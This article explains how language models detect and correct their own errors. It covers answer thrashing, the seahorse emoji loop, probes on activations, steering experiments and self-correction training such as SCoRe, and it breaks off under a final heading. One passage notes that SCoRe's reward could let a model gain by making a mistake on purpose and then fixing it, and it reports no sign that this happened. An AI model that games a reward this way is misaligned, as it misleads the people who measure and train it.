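A tester who reads only the final answer would record an ordinary mistake. To find answer thrashing, the tester has to search the reasoning for an answer that the model rejects and then repeats.

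### A wrong label in training

Anthropic traced the example to a mistake in the training data. In reinforcement learning on math problems, software typically compares the model's final answer with a stored answer, called a label, and rewards a match. The label for this problem was wrong, so the model earned a higher reward for answering 48 than for answering 24. A reward that depends only on the final answer does little to discourage correct arithmetic earlier in the response, so the model could learn to connect the problem with 48 and still work out 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

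Anthropic examined the model's activations with two tools. The results favor memorization over the simpler explanation that the model kept mishandling the factor of one half, which is possible because 48 is twice 24.

The first was an attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers can link to a concept or to an effect on the next token. The graph for the answer "48" led back to a feature that promotes writing 48, and this feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. A slip in the written algebra can't explain this early activity, because the model had not yet written any. The model could still have calculated a wrong answer internally as it read.

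The second tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced descriptions such as "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48." This suggests that the model recalled the answer rather than silently calculating it. An oracle can embellish, but it is unlikely to have produced 48 by chance. However, if Anthropic built the oracle from a copy of the same model, the oracle might have memorized the same wrong answer.

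Both readings come from a single transcript, and Anthropic does not report suppressing the feature to see whether the model then submits 24. A tester without access to the activations could instead change the numbers in the problem so that the equation becomes −(1/2)S = −15 and the right answer is 30. A model that mishandles the factor of one half would write 60. A model that has memorized the old answer would write 48 if it still recognizes the problem, and otherwise should reach 30.

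The model's own explanations are much weaker evidence. In an interview before release, one instance of Opus 4.6 described its computation as "being overridden by something external to its reasoning". Anthropic had shown a draft of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so this instance may only have been repeating the company's account. The description is also misleading, because the same network produces both the 24 and the 48.

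Both 24 and 48 are candidates for the next token. After "(−12)(−2) =", the arithmetic strongly favors 24. After "The answer is", the calculation still favors 24, but the memorized connection favors 48. The transcript fits this account only roughly, because the first 48 appeared in a line of algebra and the model sometimes wrote that the answer was 24, usually just after calling a 48 wrong.

The model's objections become part of the text it works from, so they could make 48 less likely. But every rejected 48 also stays in that text, which may make another 48 more likely. Verma's small coding models often wrote a nearly identical program when their failed one was still in the prompt.

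### Variable names and other memorized sequences

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reported that thrashing can also occur without a wrong label. In code, for example, the model may repeatedly try to write one variable name and produce another. Anthropic now attributes thrashing more broadly to memorized sequences.

Suppose a program calls a variable "total_cost", but the model has seen "total_price" in the same kind of line thousands of times. After "total_", "price" may be more probable than "cost", even though the correct name appears earlier in the program. Once the model has written the wrong name, it can compare the two and still make the same substitution on its next attempt. This can happen even if nobody ever marked "total_price" as a correct answer.

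The revision leaves the triangle example intact. A model can memorize a sequence that conflicts with its reasoning because of a wrong label or because the sequence appears often in the training text, so correcting the labels would not remove every case.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about one in 10,000 training transcripts. It was around 70 percent less common in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate of roughly three in 10,000 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not expect it to occur at an appreciable rate in real use. These figures count only cases in which the model flagged the wrong word and struggled with it. If a memorized answer displaces the right one without being flagged, the case looks like any other error.

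Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output in its response to the user. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items, which avoided repeating the rejected answer but still failed the task.

A recovery doesn't prove that recognizing the error made the right answer more likely. Suppose a model writes the wrong answer in 80 percent of attempts, whatever it has written before. Over ten attempts, the chance that it writes the right answer at least once is

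1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If the model rejects every wrong answer and stops at the first right one, its reasoning ends on the right answer in 89 percent of cases. Its verdicts determine whether it tries again or stops, but they do not improve any single attempt. A generation-verification gap arises in the same way.

However, the final response is one more attempt, so if the odds never changed, it would be wrong 80 percent of the time even after the reasoning had settled on the right answer. Since Mythos Preview usually got the response right, either the text of its reasoning lowered the odds of the wrong word, or those odds were never that high and the repeated failures were partly bad luck. Comparing the probability of the right word before and after each objection would show which explanation is right.

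Anthropic also tracked activation patterns that it associates with emotion concepts. On average across 40 cases in Mythos Preview, the patterns for "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. Such activity alone doesn't identify thrashing, because in Opus 4.6 a feature linked to panic was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress.

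### What later system cards report

Anthropic's next reports tracked related behavior but gave no new rate for thrashing. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) measured expressions of frustration, sustained uncertainty and angry outbursts during training. Mythos 5 had more outbursts than Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 was more prone to anxious uncertainty. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause of these behaviors.

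Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer. It counts training episodes with at least ten "answer reversions", in which the model commits to an answer and then changes it. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate of these episodes among the models compared. In such an episode, the model keeps changing which answer it treats as correct, whereas Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 but did not consistently write it. An episode can involve both, but a fall in reversions does not show that thrashing has become rarer.

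Anthropic also estimates that only about 1 percent of the distress expressed by Mythos 5.1 came from broken or impossible tasks. The rest came from tasks that were hard to do or verify. Most thrashing might still come from wrong labels, because thrashing is only one thing that can accompany expressions of distress.

The report on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic discusses such behavior in the welfare assessment section of these reports, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November assessment "contained few surprises". That remark is too general to show whether the rate of thrashing changed.

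### The seahorse emoji

A better-known loop begins when a user asks a chatbot for the seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but some models write a different emoji, say that it is wrong and try again. Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, investigated these loops in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025).

The loop starts from a false belief, shared by many people, that a seahorse emoji exists. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that models may have picked up the belief from people's writing. Models and people may also both infer it from the many other sea animals in Unicode, the standard that defines which emoji exist. A formal proposal to add a seahorse failed in 2018.

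*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation of how the wrong symbol gets written. Step by step, the loop works like this:

1. The model begins a reply such as "Here it is:", so the next token should be an emoji.
2. Its layers build an internal state, the activations that determine the next token. For the word "hello", this state would resemble the list of numbers stored for the token "hello". For the seahorse, it combines "seahorse" with "emoji".
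3. The output layer compares the state with the numbers stored for every token in the vocabulary. None of them represents a seahorse emoji, so a near match, such as a horse or a fish, gets the highest probability.
4. The software adds that symbol to the text.
5. The model now processes the horse as part of its input. The horse doesn't match the request, and the model writes that it made a mistake.
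6. When the model tries again, it builds much the same internal state, and the output layer still has no seahorse to match it with.

The comparison in step 3 is a dot product. The output layer multiplies each number in the state by the corresponding number for the token and adds up the results:

score = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₃u₃ + …

Here h is the internal state and u is the list stored for the token. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for a toy version. Suppose they stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and the state is (1, 1, 1):

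| | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seahorse emoji (not in the vocabulary)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Fish emoji** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Horse emoji** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **The word "horse"** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fish and the horse tie for the best available score, which shows how a model could alternate between them. The output layer also can't indicate that nothing matched well, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and some token gets the highest probability.

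Vogel studied the internal states with the logit lens, a method the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. *The logit lens* explains that the output layer's comparison also works on the state at an earlier layer, so researchers can see which tokens that state is closest to before the model finishes its computation. Like a probe, this method doesn't show what causes the final choice.

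### How the two causes differ

In both loops, the model recognizes the wrong token only after writing it. Opus 4.6 wrote the correct token, "24", several times, but a memorized answer competed with it. The seahorse case has no correct token.

The remarks about the error also differ. When Opus 4.6 wrote that 48 was wrong and 24 was right, both statements were true. A model that writes "that's a horse" is also correct, but if it then promises the real seahorse emoji, it has missed the original mistake, which was to say that the emoji existed. No replacement symbol can fix that. The seahorse loop is thus a failure to locate the error, like changing 74 − 15 in the pencil problem and leaving the 74 alone.

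A tester could tell the two causes apart by blocking the token the model keeps writing and rejecting. If Opus 4.6 couldn't write 48, its next most probable answer might well be 24. If a model trying to write the seahorse emoji couldn't write the horse emoji, it would probably write the fish emoji.

The seahorse loop ends when the model has the information that the emoji doesn't exist. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that ChatGPT went back and forth without giving an answer, while Gemini and Meta AI replied that there was no such emoji. Both also had information about the blog post on the phenomenon, so they may have gotten this fact from writing about the loop itself.

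## Looking inside the model for a verdict it does not act on

In its thrashing example, Anthropic found a feature in the model's activations that promotes writing 48. Other researchers have searched activations for a more general signal of whether the model's answer is wrong. They often find one, even where the text shows little doubt. It is much harder to show that the model uses this signal to write its next answer.

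### Reading a signal and testing its effect

To train a probe, a tester collects right and wrong answers, records the activations at one token and one layer for each, and fits a weight to every number:

P(wrong) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

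A probe can score well even if the model has made no judgment. In the pencil problem, the activations contain 7, 12 and 74, so a flexible probe might itself learn to check the product. It might also learn to recognize hard questions, which models get wrong more often.

Real information about an error may also have no effect on the output. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and later layers use only the first to choose between 59 and 69. If the second number is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, a probe can separate wrong answers from right ones perfectly, but the model will still write 59.

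In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction in a model's activations perfectly separated real entities from unreal ones, but it lay about 83 degrees from the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. Moving the activations one unit along the first direction therefore moves them only 0.12 units along the second. For a choice of output format, a single direction both revealed and controlled the choice. According to the paper, the angle alone doesn't predict whether an edit will work.

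Researchers test whether activations affect the output by editing them. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, and if the output changes to match the first run, the copied activations were enough to cause the change. Ablation replaces activations with something uninformative, such as an average over many prompts. If the output stays the same, the model may not need that information, or there may be a copy at another token.

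### Two accounts of confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) starts from two models of confidence in decision neuroscience. In a first-order model, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can indicate that the answer is wrong.

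They compare the two signals to recall and recognition. A person who can't recall the capital of Australia may say Sydney and then recognize that it is wrong. Writing an answer is like recall, while judging a finished answer is like recognition, because the model can process the question and the answer together.

A first-order system could detect some of its errors under greedy decoding, although Kumaran and colleagues argue that it cannot, since the answer it chose always has the highest probability. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.40, Canberra 0.35 and Melbourne 0.25. It answers Sydney, but these probabilities imply a 60 percent chance that the answer is wrong. A first-order system could flag it, though it would have no reason to prefer Canberra. The case for a second signal therefore depends on experiments.

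The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and 7,227 trivia questions. It had three stages, all with greedy decoding:

1. The model answers without giving any reasoning and states its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model sees the question and its answer, and replies Y or N to whether the answer is correct.
3. The model sees the question, its answer and its verdict, and says what it believes the correct answer is.

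Token probabilities and stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. But among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would flag with an AUROC of 0.737, while token probabilities did no better than chance (0.481). Something other than the answer's probability evidently affects the model's verdict.

That signal may reflect the model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. This held for four ordinary models and four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how the model later chose between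 answering and abstaining.

### What happened to the errors the model flagged

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second. Its verdicts were lenient: it approved 98 percent of its right answers and about 68 percent of its wrong ones. It revised more than 97 percent of the errors it flagged and 27 percent of those it missed. Revisions succeeded about 28 to 40 percent of the time, whatever the verdict had been. For answers that were wrong at first, the success rate was about a third:

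| | Wrong answers | Changed | Fixed, if a third of changes succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as wrong** | 540 | 528 | 176 (33%) |
| **Approved** | 1,224 | 328 | 109 (9%) |

Unlike Li's totals, these counts show what happened after each verdict. Gemma fixed errors it had flagged more than three times as often as errors it had approved, but only because it changed flagged answers more often. When it changed an answer, the new one was no more likely to be right if Gemma had flagged the old one. Nearly two-fifths of the errors it fixed were in answers it had just approved.

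Kumaran and colleagues argue that, because greedy decoding rules out lucky sampling, the improvement must come from the second evaluation. But only the first prompt forbade reasoning, and the second answers often contained some. Huang and colleagues criticized weak first prompts like this one. Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the original question again with reasoning allowed and the first answer hidden, so some of the gain may come from solving the question afresh.

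### The token after the answer

In the second prompt, a line break separates the model's answer from the request to verify it. The model reads from left to right, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. An earlier paper from the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), found that a model stores a confidence signal at this token before anyone asks for a rating.

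Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the activations there, at layer 30 of 62. They compared them with the best prediction they could make without the activations, mostly from the answer's probability, the stated confidence and the strength of the verdict. The table shows the AUROCs:

| What is predicted | Without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict, all answers** | 0.908 | 0.986 |
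| **Verdict, wrong answers only** | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| **Whether a wrong answer changes** | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| **Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right** | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows concern the verdict the model will give on its own answer, and that verdict is often wrong. The probe's reading correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. So the probe mostly detected the verdict the model went on to give.

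The probe also detected some doubt that Gemma's stated verdict left out. Among the wrong answers that Gemma approved, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would change anyway with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 without the activations.

To test whether the signal affects the verdict, the researchers replaced the answer in the second prompt with averaged, uninformative input on 1,000 questions. This lowered d′, the statistic Kou and colleagues also used, from 1.17 to 0.09. Here d′ measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 percent of the loss. A probe could also read the verdict at the next token, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

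Ablating the line break alone had no effect. Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 22 lowered d′ to −0.21, so the verdicts no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. At layer 27, ablating that token left d′ at 0.82, and ablating both that token and the line break lowered it to 0.31. The two therefore seem to carry some of the same information. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern.

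Restoring the line break may have brought back the answer itself rather than a finished verdict, and later layers could then have evaluated that answer. The tests also measured only the Y or N. Kumaran and colleagues did not check whether editing the signal improved the second answer, so they showed that the signal can affect a verdict but not that it helps the model write a correct answer.

### Predicting which revisions succeed

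The last row of the table shows correctability, or whether the model can fix an error once it changes its answer. It covers the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed. The model's outputs scored 0.475, slightly below chance, so they were not useful predictors. The probe's score of 0.614 was statistically better but modest. Given one successful revision and one failed revision, the probe would rank them correctly about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

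Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix the error. The probe may partly measure how well the model knows the topic, so they also sampled 20 answers to each question and counted how many were right. When they added this count to the other predictors of a right second answer, the AUROC was 0.915, and adding the probe raised it only to 0.934.

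Scores were higher in other settings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.679, compared with 0.575 without activations. For Gemma on a task with three possible labels, it reached 0.862. Rejecting one label in that task leaves only two, and when the model flagged a wrong label and changed it, the new one was right 89.6 percent of the time. Correctability probes trained on this task scored close to chance on trivia, and vice versa, which is evidence against a single internal signal that an error is fixable.

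Gemma also judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o. On these answers, the probe predicted successful corrections with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, but this is an easier test. Gemma could already answer most of the questions, so a probe could do well by separating the questions Gemma could answer from those it couldn't.

### Hazards that a probe found and the text missed

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps between activations and text in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen2.5-7B and asked it to identify any that needed action. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. A probe on the model's activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 percent) in its text.

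The researchers tried to close the gap by editing activations in four ways:

- **Concept steering** used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 labeled concepts that a tester can set by hand.
- **Feature steering** used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. It found 3,695 features linked to hazards, and the researchers set the top 20 to their average level in hazards the model had caught.
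- **Activation patching**, as they call it, added the average difference between caught and missed hazards to the last token's activations at layer 22.
- **Truthfulness steering** added a similar difference at layer 23.

A useful edit should catch missed hazards without losing those the model already caught:

| | Missed hazards now caught | Caught hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept steering, best setting** | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
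| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| **Feature steering** | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| **Activation patching, strength 1** | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| **Activation patching, strength 5** | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| **Truthfulness steering, strength 1** | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| **Truthfulness steering, strength 10** | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

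Concept steering did no better than random changes. Basu and colleagues suggest that feature steering failed because later layers compensated for the edit. The edit may also have been too weak to have an effect, and they report no case in which the same procedure changed an output.

Strong truthfulness steering worked best but left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncaught. The researchers did not test a random direction at strength 10 as a control, though one at strength 5 did more harm than good. They also calculated the truthfulness direction from the same cases they tested it on, which favors the method. The table covers only hazardous cases, so it doesn't show how many benign cases were falsely flagged because of the edits.

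### Why the two percentages cannot be subtracted

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. They calculate it by treating the probe's AUROC of 0.982 as 98.2 percent and subtracting the model's detection rate of 45.1 percent. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across every possible threshold, so 0.982 does not mean that the probe catches 98.2 percent of hazards. A detection rate is measured at a single threshold and doesn't account for false alarms.

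One way to put the two on the same scale is to calculate an AUROC for the text. For a plain yes-or-no verdict, this is

AUROC = (share of hazards caught + share of benign cases left alone) / 2

Qwen left 84.4 percent of benign cases alone, so its text scores (0.451 + 0.844) / 2, or about 0.65. The two can also be compared directly on accuracy, which was 96 percent for the probe and 70 percent for the text. The probe did much better by either measure, but the difference is well short of 53 points.

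The cases themselves could account for much of what remains. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A rule that called every doctor-written case hazardous would score 0.83 on the same scale without any medical knowledge. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so the probe may have relied mostly on wording. Unlike the model, the probe also learned from the doctors' labels, which counted privacy concerns and missed prescriptions as hazards.

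The text score was probably too low as well. Software searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the detection rate from 45.1 to 72.9 percent. That leaves 39 missed hazards instead of 79, so about half of the errors the edits were meant to fix may not have been errors.

### Arithmetic errors

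Arithmetic allows a cleaner test because the right answer is a specific number, which researchers can train a probe to predict. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, 2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model, three-digit additions such as 327 + 471. They read the activations at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. One probe predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the right answer. Both were over 90 percent accurate in the later layers, even though the model got half the sums wrong. Classifiers that predicted whether the model's digit would be right were also over 90 percent accurate.

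The second probe might have been doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked by probing layer 5, where the digits of both input numbers were already almost perfectly readable. If the probe could add, it should have succeeded there, but it found the right answer reliably only in much later layers. The researchers conclude that the activations probably contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines.

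They then used an error detector trained on these sums to check 685 addition steps in word problems. It flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right. For each flagged step, the software added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8 percent) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. So even when the software pointed out the wrong step, the model usually failed to produce the right number. The researchers did not compare this with asking the model to redo the step without suggesting that it was wrong.

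A model can also compute the right result and still approve a wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Bertolazzi and colleagues had small models check sums with inserted errors. The models relied on parts of the network that compare digits superficially, and this check ran before higher layers had finished the arithmetic. The correct total would then be computed too late to affect the verdict.

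### Probes that mostly track difficulty

A probe that separates right solutions from wrong ones across many problems may still be poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on math solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. The text gave little sign of the errors, as stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

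When the model wrote 12 solutions to each problem and the probe chose one, 62 percent of the choices were right, compared with 56 percent for random choice and 75 percent for majority voting. At least one solution was right for 88 percent of the problems, so that was the highest score possible. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the probe did slightly worse than random choice. The probe gave wrong solutions somewhat higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, so it tracked more than difficulty, but not enough to be much use for choosing between solutions.

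Yuan and colleagues also had the models retry only their wrong answers. Accuracy rose by just one point for each model, so even perfect detection would have helped very little. Steering away from the probe's error direction gained at most four points. Copying activations from right solutions into new attempts made the output worse, and in one setting reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. But the damage from copying activations doesn't establish what the original signal was doing.

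Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 ways of steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,273 medical questions and found no gain in accuracy. The same method did change how often the model refused requests, which suggests that the method itself can work. Erasing the direction linked to failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did not lower it. The failure signal seems to overlap with activity that the model needs to answer correctly, so editing one disturbs the other.

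### Right answers recovered from failed reasoning

Patching activations from a wrong solution can sometimes produce the right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school problems step by step. They then copied the activations of one token at a time into a run where the prompt asked for the answer alone. Without patching, the model got 8.7 percent of these answers right. For 99.5 percent of the problems, including most of those where the step-by-step solution had failed, at least one patch led to the right answer.

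The "at least one" criterion allows many attempts. The researchers patched 17 layers for each token, so a solution of 100 tokens gives 1,700 chances, and they needed the correct answer to know which patch had worked. When they replaced the activations in successful patches with random numbers, 20.7 percent still produced the right answer. Patches taken from verbs and names often made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to, so some of these recoveries may be new solutions. The experiment shows that failed reasoning can contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the model had judged its answer wrong.

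### Which information reaches the output

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) suggests why a probe can find information that the model does not report. The researchers found a direction in the activations for each word in a model's vocabulary that makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to write that word now or later. They then split the internal representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder.

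The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the representation. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item and name it, replacing this part with the same part from another item's representation put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the rest did so in 5 percent. A probe can use all of the activations, so it may score well by using information from the part that has little effect on what the model reports.

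Information can also affect the text without passing through the part of the model that supports its reports. In one experiment, researchers swapped the model's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Similarly, an edit might change a model's verdict on its answer without changing its next answer, or change the next answer without changing the verdict. A tester who edits a signal linked to errors should therefore measure the verdict and the revised answer separately.

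## Getting a model's verdicts to change its answers

Editing a model's activations has rarely turned a signal that the model made an error into a correct answer. Developers can also retrain the model to revise its answers, most obviously by showing it examples in which a correct answer follows a wrong one. This often fails because the model can do well on these examples without learning to use its judgment of the first answer.

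### Training on corrected mistakes

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of revised solutions to MATH problems. After the model solved each problem, the researchers told it to correct the error in its solution, "if any". One training set contained only revisions in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another paired a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding pairs of right answers to each set, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

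The last row shows SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed instead. All figures are percentages of all problems:

| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| **Successful revisions** | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| **Successful revisions, plus right pairs** | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
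| **Paired answers** | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| **Paired answers, plus right pairs** | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **SCoRe** | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After training on successful revisions alone, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Every first answer in that training set was wrong, so the model had no examples of a right answer to keep. When the paired-answer training set also included pairs in which both answers were right, revision no longer fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then barely edit it.

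They also found that the errors in the training examples differ from those the model makes after training, a problem called distribution shift. In a programming version of the experiment, the model could repair 47.3 percent of another model's faulty programs before training on paired answers and 59.8 percent afterwards. But when it revised its own programs on a different test, its score fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

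### Catching an error and repeating it

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on inserted errors could teach a model to correct itself (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, ICLR 2026). They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. In 20 percent of the training solutions, they inserted a wrong step and the words "Ah! I made a mistake" before between one and four of the correct steps. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction but not the wrong step.

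To test a model, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model continue. Some of these errors came from the program that had made the training errors. Others were natural errors by a copy of the model that had trained only on correct solutions.

On multiplication, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognized 100 percent of inserted errors and corrected 99 percent. It recognized 78 percent of natural errors but corrected only 40 percent. On Sudoku, it recognized 94 percent of inserted errors but only 8 percent of natural ones. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

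The program that inserted the errors could produce realistic ones. For at least 95 percent of a sample of natural multiplication errors, it produced exactly the same wrong step within 10,000 tries. But it could not reproduce which errors the model makes on which problems. A model can usually correct someone else's error by redoing the step, as with the errors that Phan and colleagues inserted, but it is likely to repeat its own.

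Qwen also often repeated its original step after admitting a mistake. Wu and colleagues write that a model "almost always" did this when it recognized an error but failed to correct it. Their count is lower. Qwen repeated the original error in 25 percent of the multiplication cases it failed to correct. Even if it had recognized every error it repeated, those repeats would make up only about 39 percent of the errors it recognized but didn't correct.

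Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned one circuit that computes a step and a separate one that checks it, without learning to use the result of the check to change the computation. They did not look for these circuits in the activations. Raising the temperature to 1.0 didn't significantly change Qwen's recognition or correction rates, so the failures weren't just due to greedy decoding.

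### Rewarding improvement between attempts

SCoRe avoids the distribution shift by training on the model's own attempts as it learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts does this too, but when Kumar and colleagues tried it, both answers improved and the difference between them did not. Giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward on the training problems as real correction does. SCoRe makes that strategy less attractive in two stages:

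1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't do well by perfecting the first answer and repeating it.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus if the second is better than the first.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second stage rewards

r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

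minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The multiplier α is ideally greater than 1. If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1.

Under this formula, a model could raise its reward by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. There is no sign that this happened, because first answers scored 60.0 percent both with and without the bonus. Second answers scored 64.4 percent with the bonus and 62.6 percent without it. Leaving out the first stage lowered the score on second answers to 61.4 percent.

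Revision lowered the model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model became better at telling which answers to leave alone, since its fixes would also have fallen if it had simply changed fewer answers. It still fixed only 14.5 percent of its wrong answers.

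On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the gain came mainly from correcting wrong answers. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent. The model scored 52.4 percent on the first attempt and 64.6 percent on the second.

### How reasoning models came to check their work

Reasoning models check their work within one long response. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and the response had the required format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of checking, but during training it began to pause and reconsider. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively"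 often mark these points, and that responses grew longer as accuracy rose.

Rewarding a correct final answer can strengthen checking because the reward applies to everything the model wrote before that answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times and checks its work in 10 of those attempts. If those 10 reach the right answer more often than the other 90, training makes the tokens in their checks more likely. The checks also address errors the model has just made, so there is no distribution shift.

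Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows occasionally. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model on 500 math questions and found that it already wrote remarks such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that models that tended to verify and backtrack from the start gained more from reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle. Models that lacked these habits could also make large gains after a little fine-tuning on examples of them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek developed R1 to fix R1-Zero's poor readability and mixing of languages, and first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. These examples may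 also have shown R1 how to check its work.

### How often the checking changes an answer

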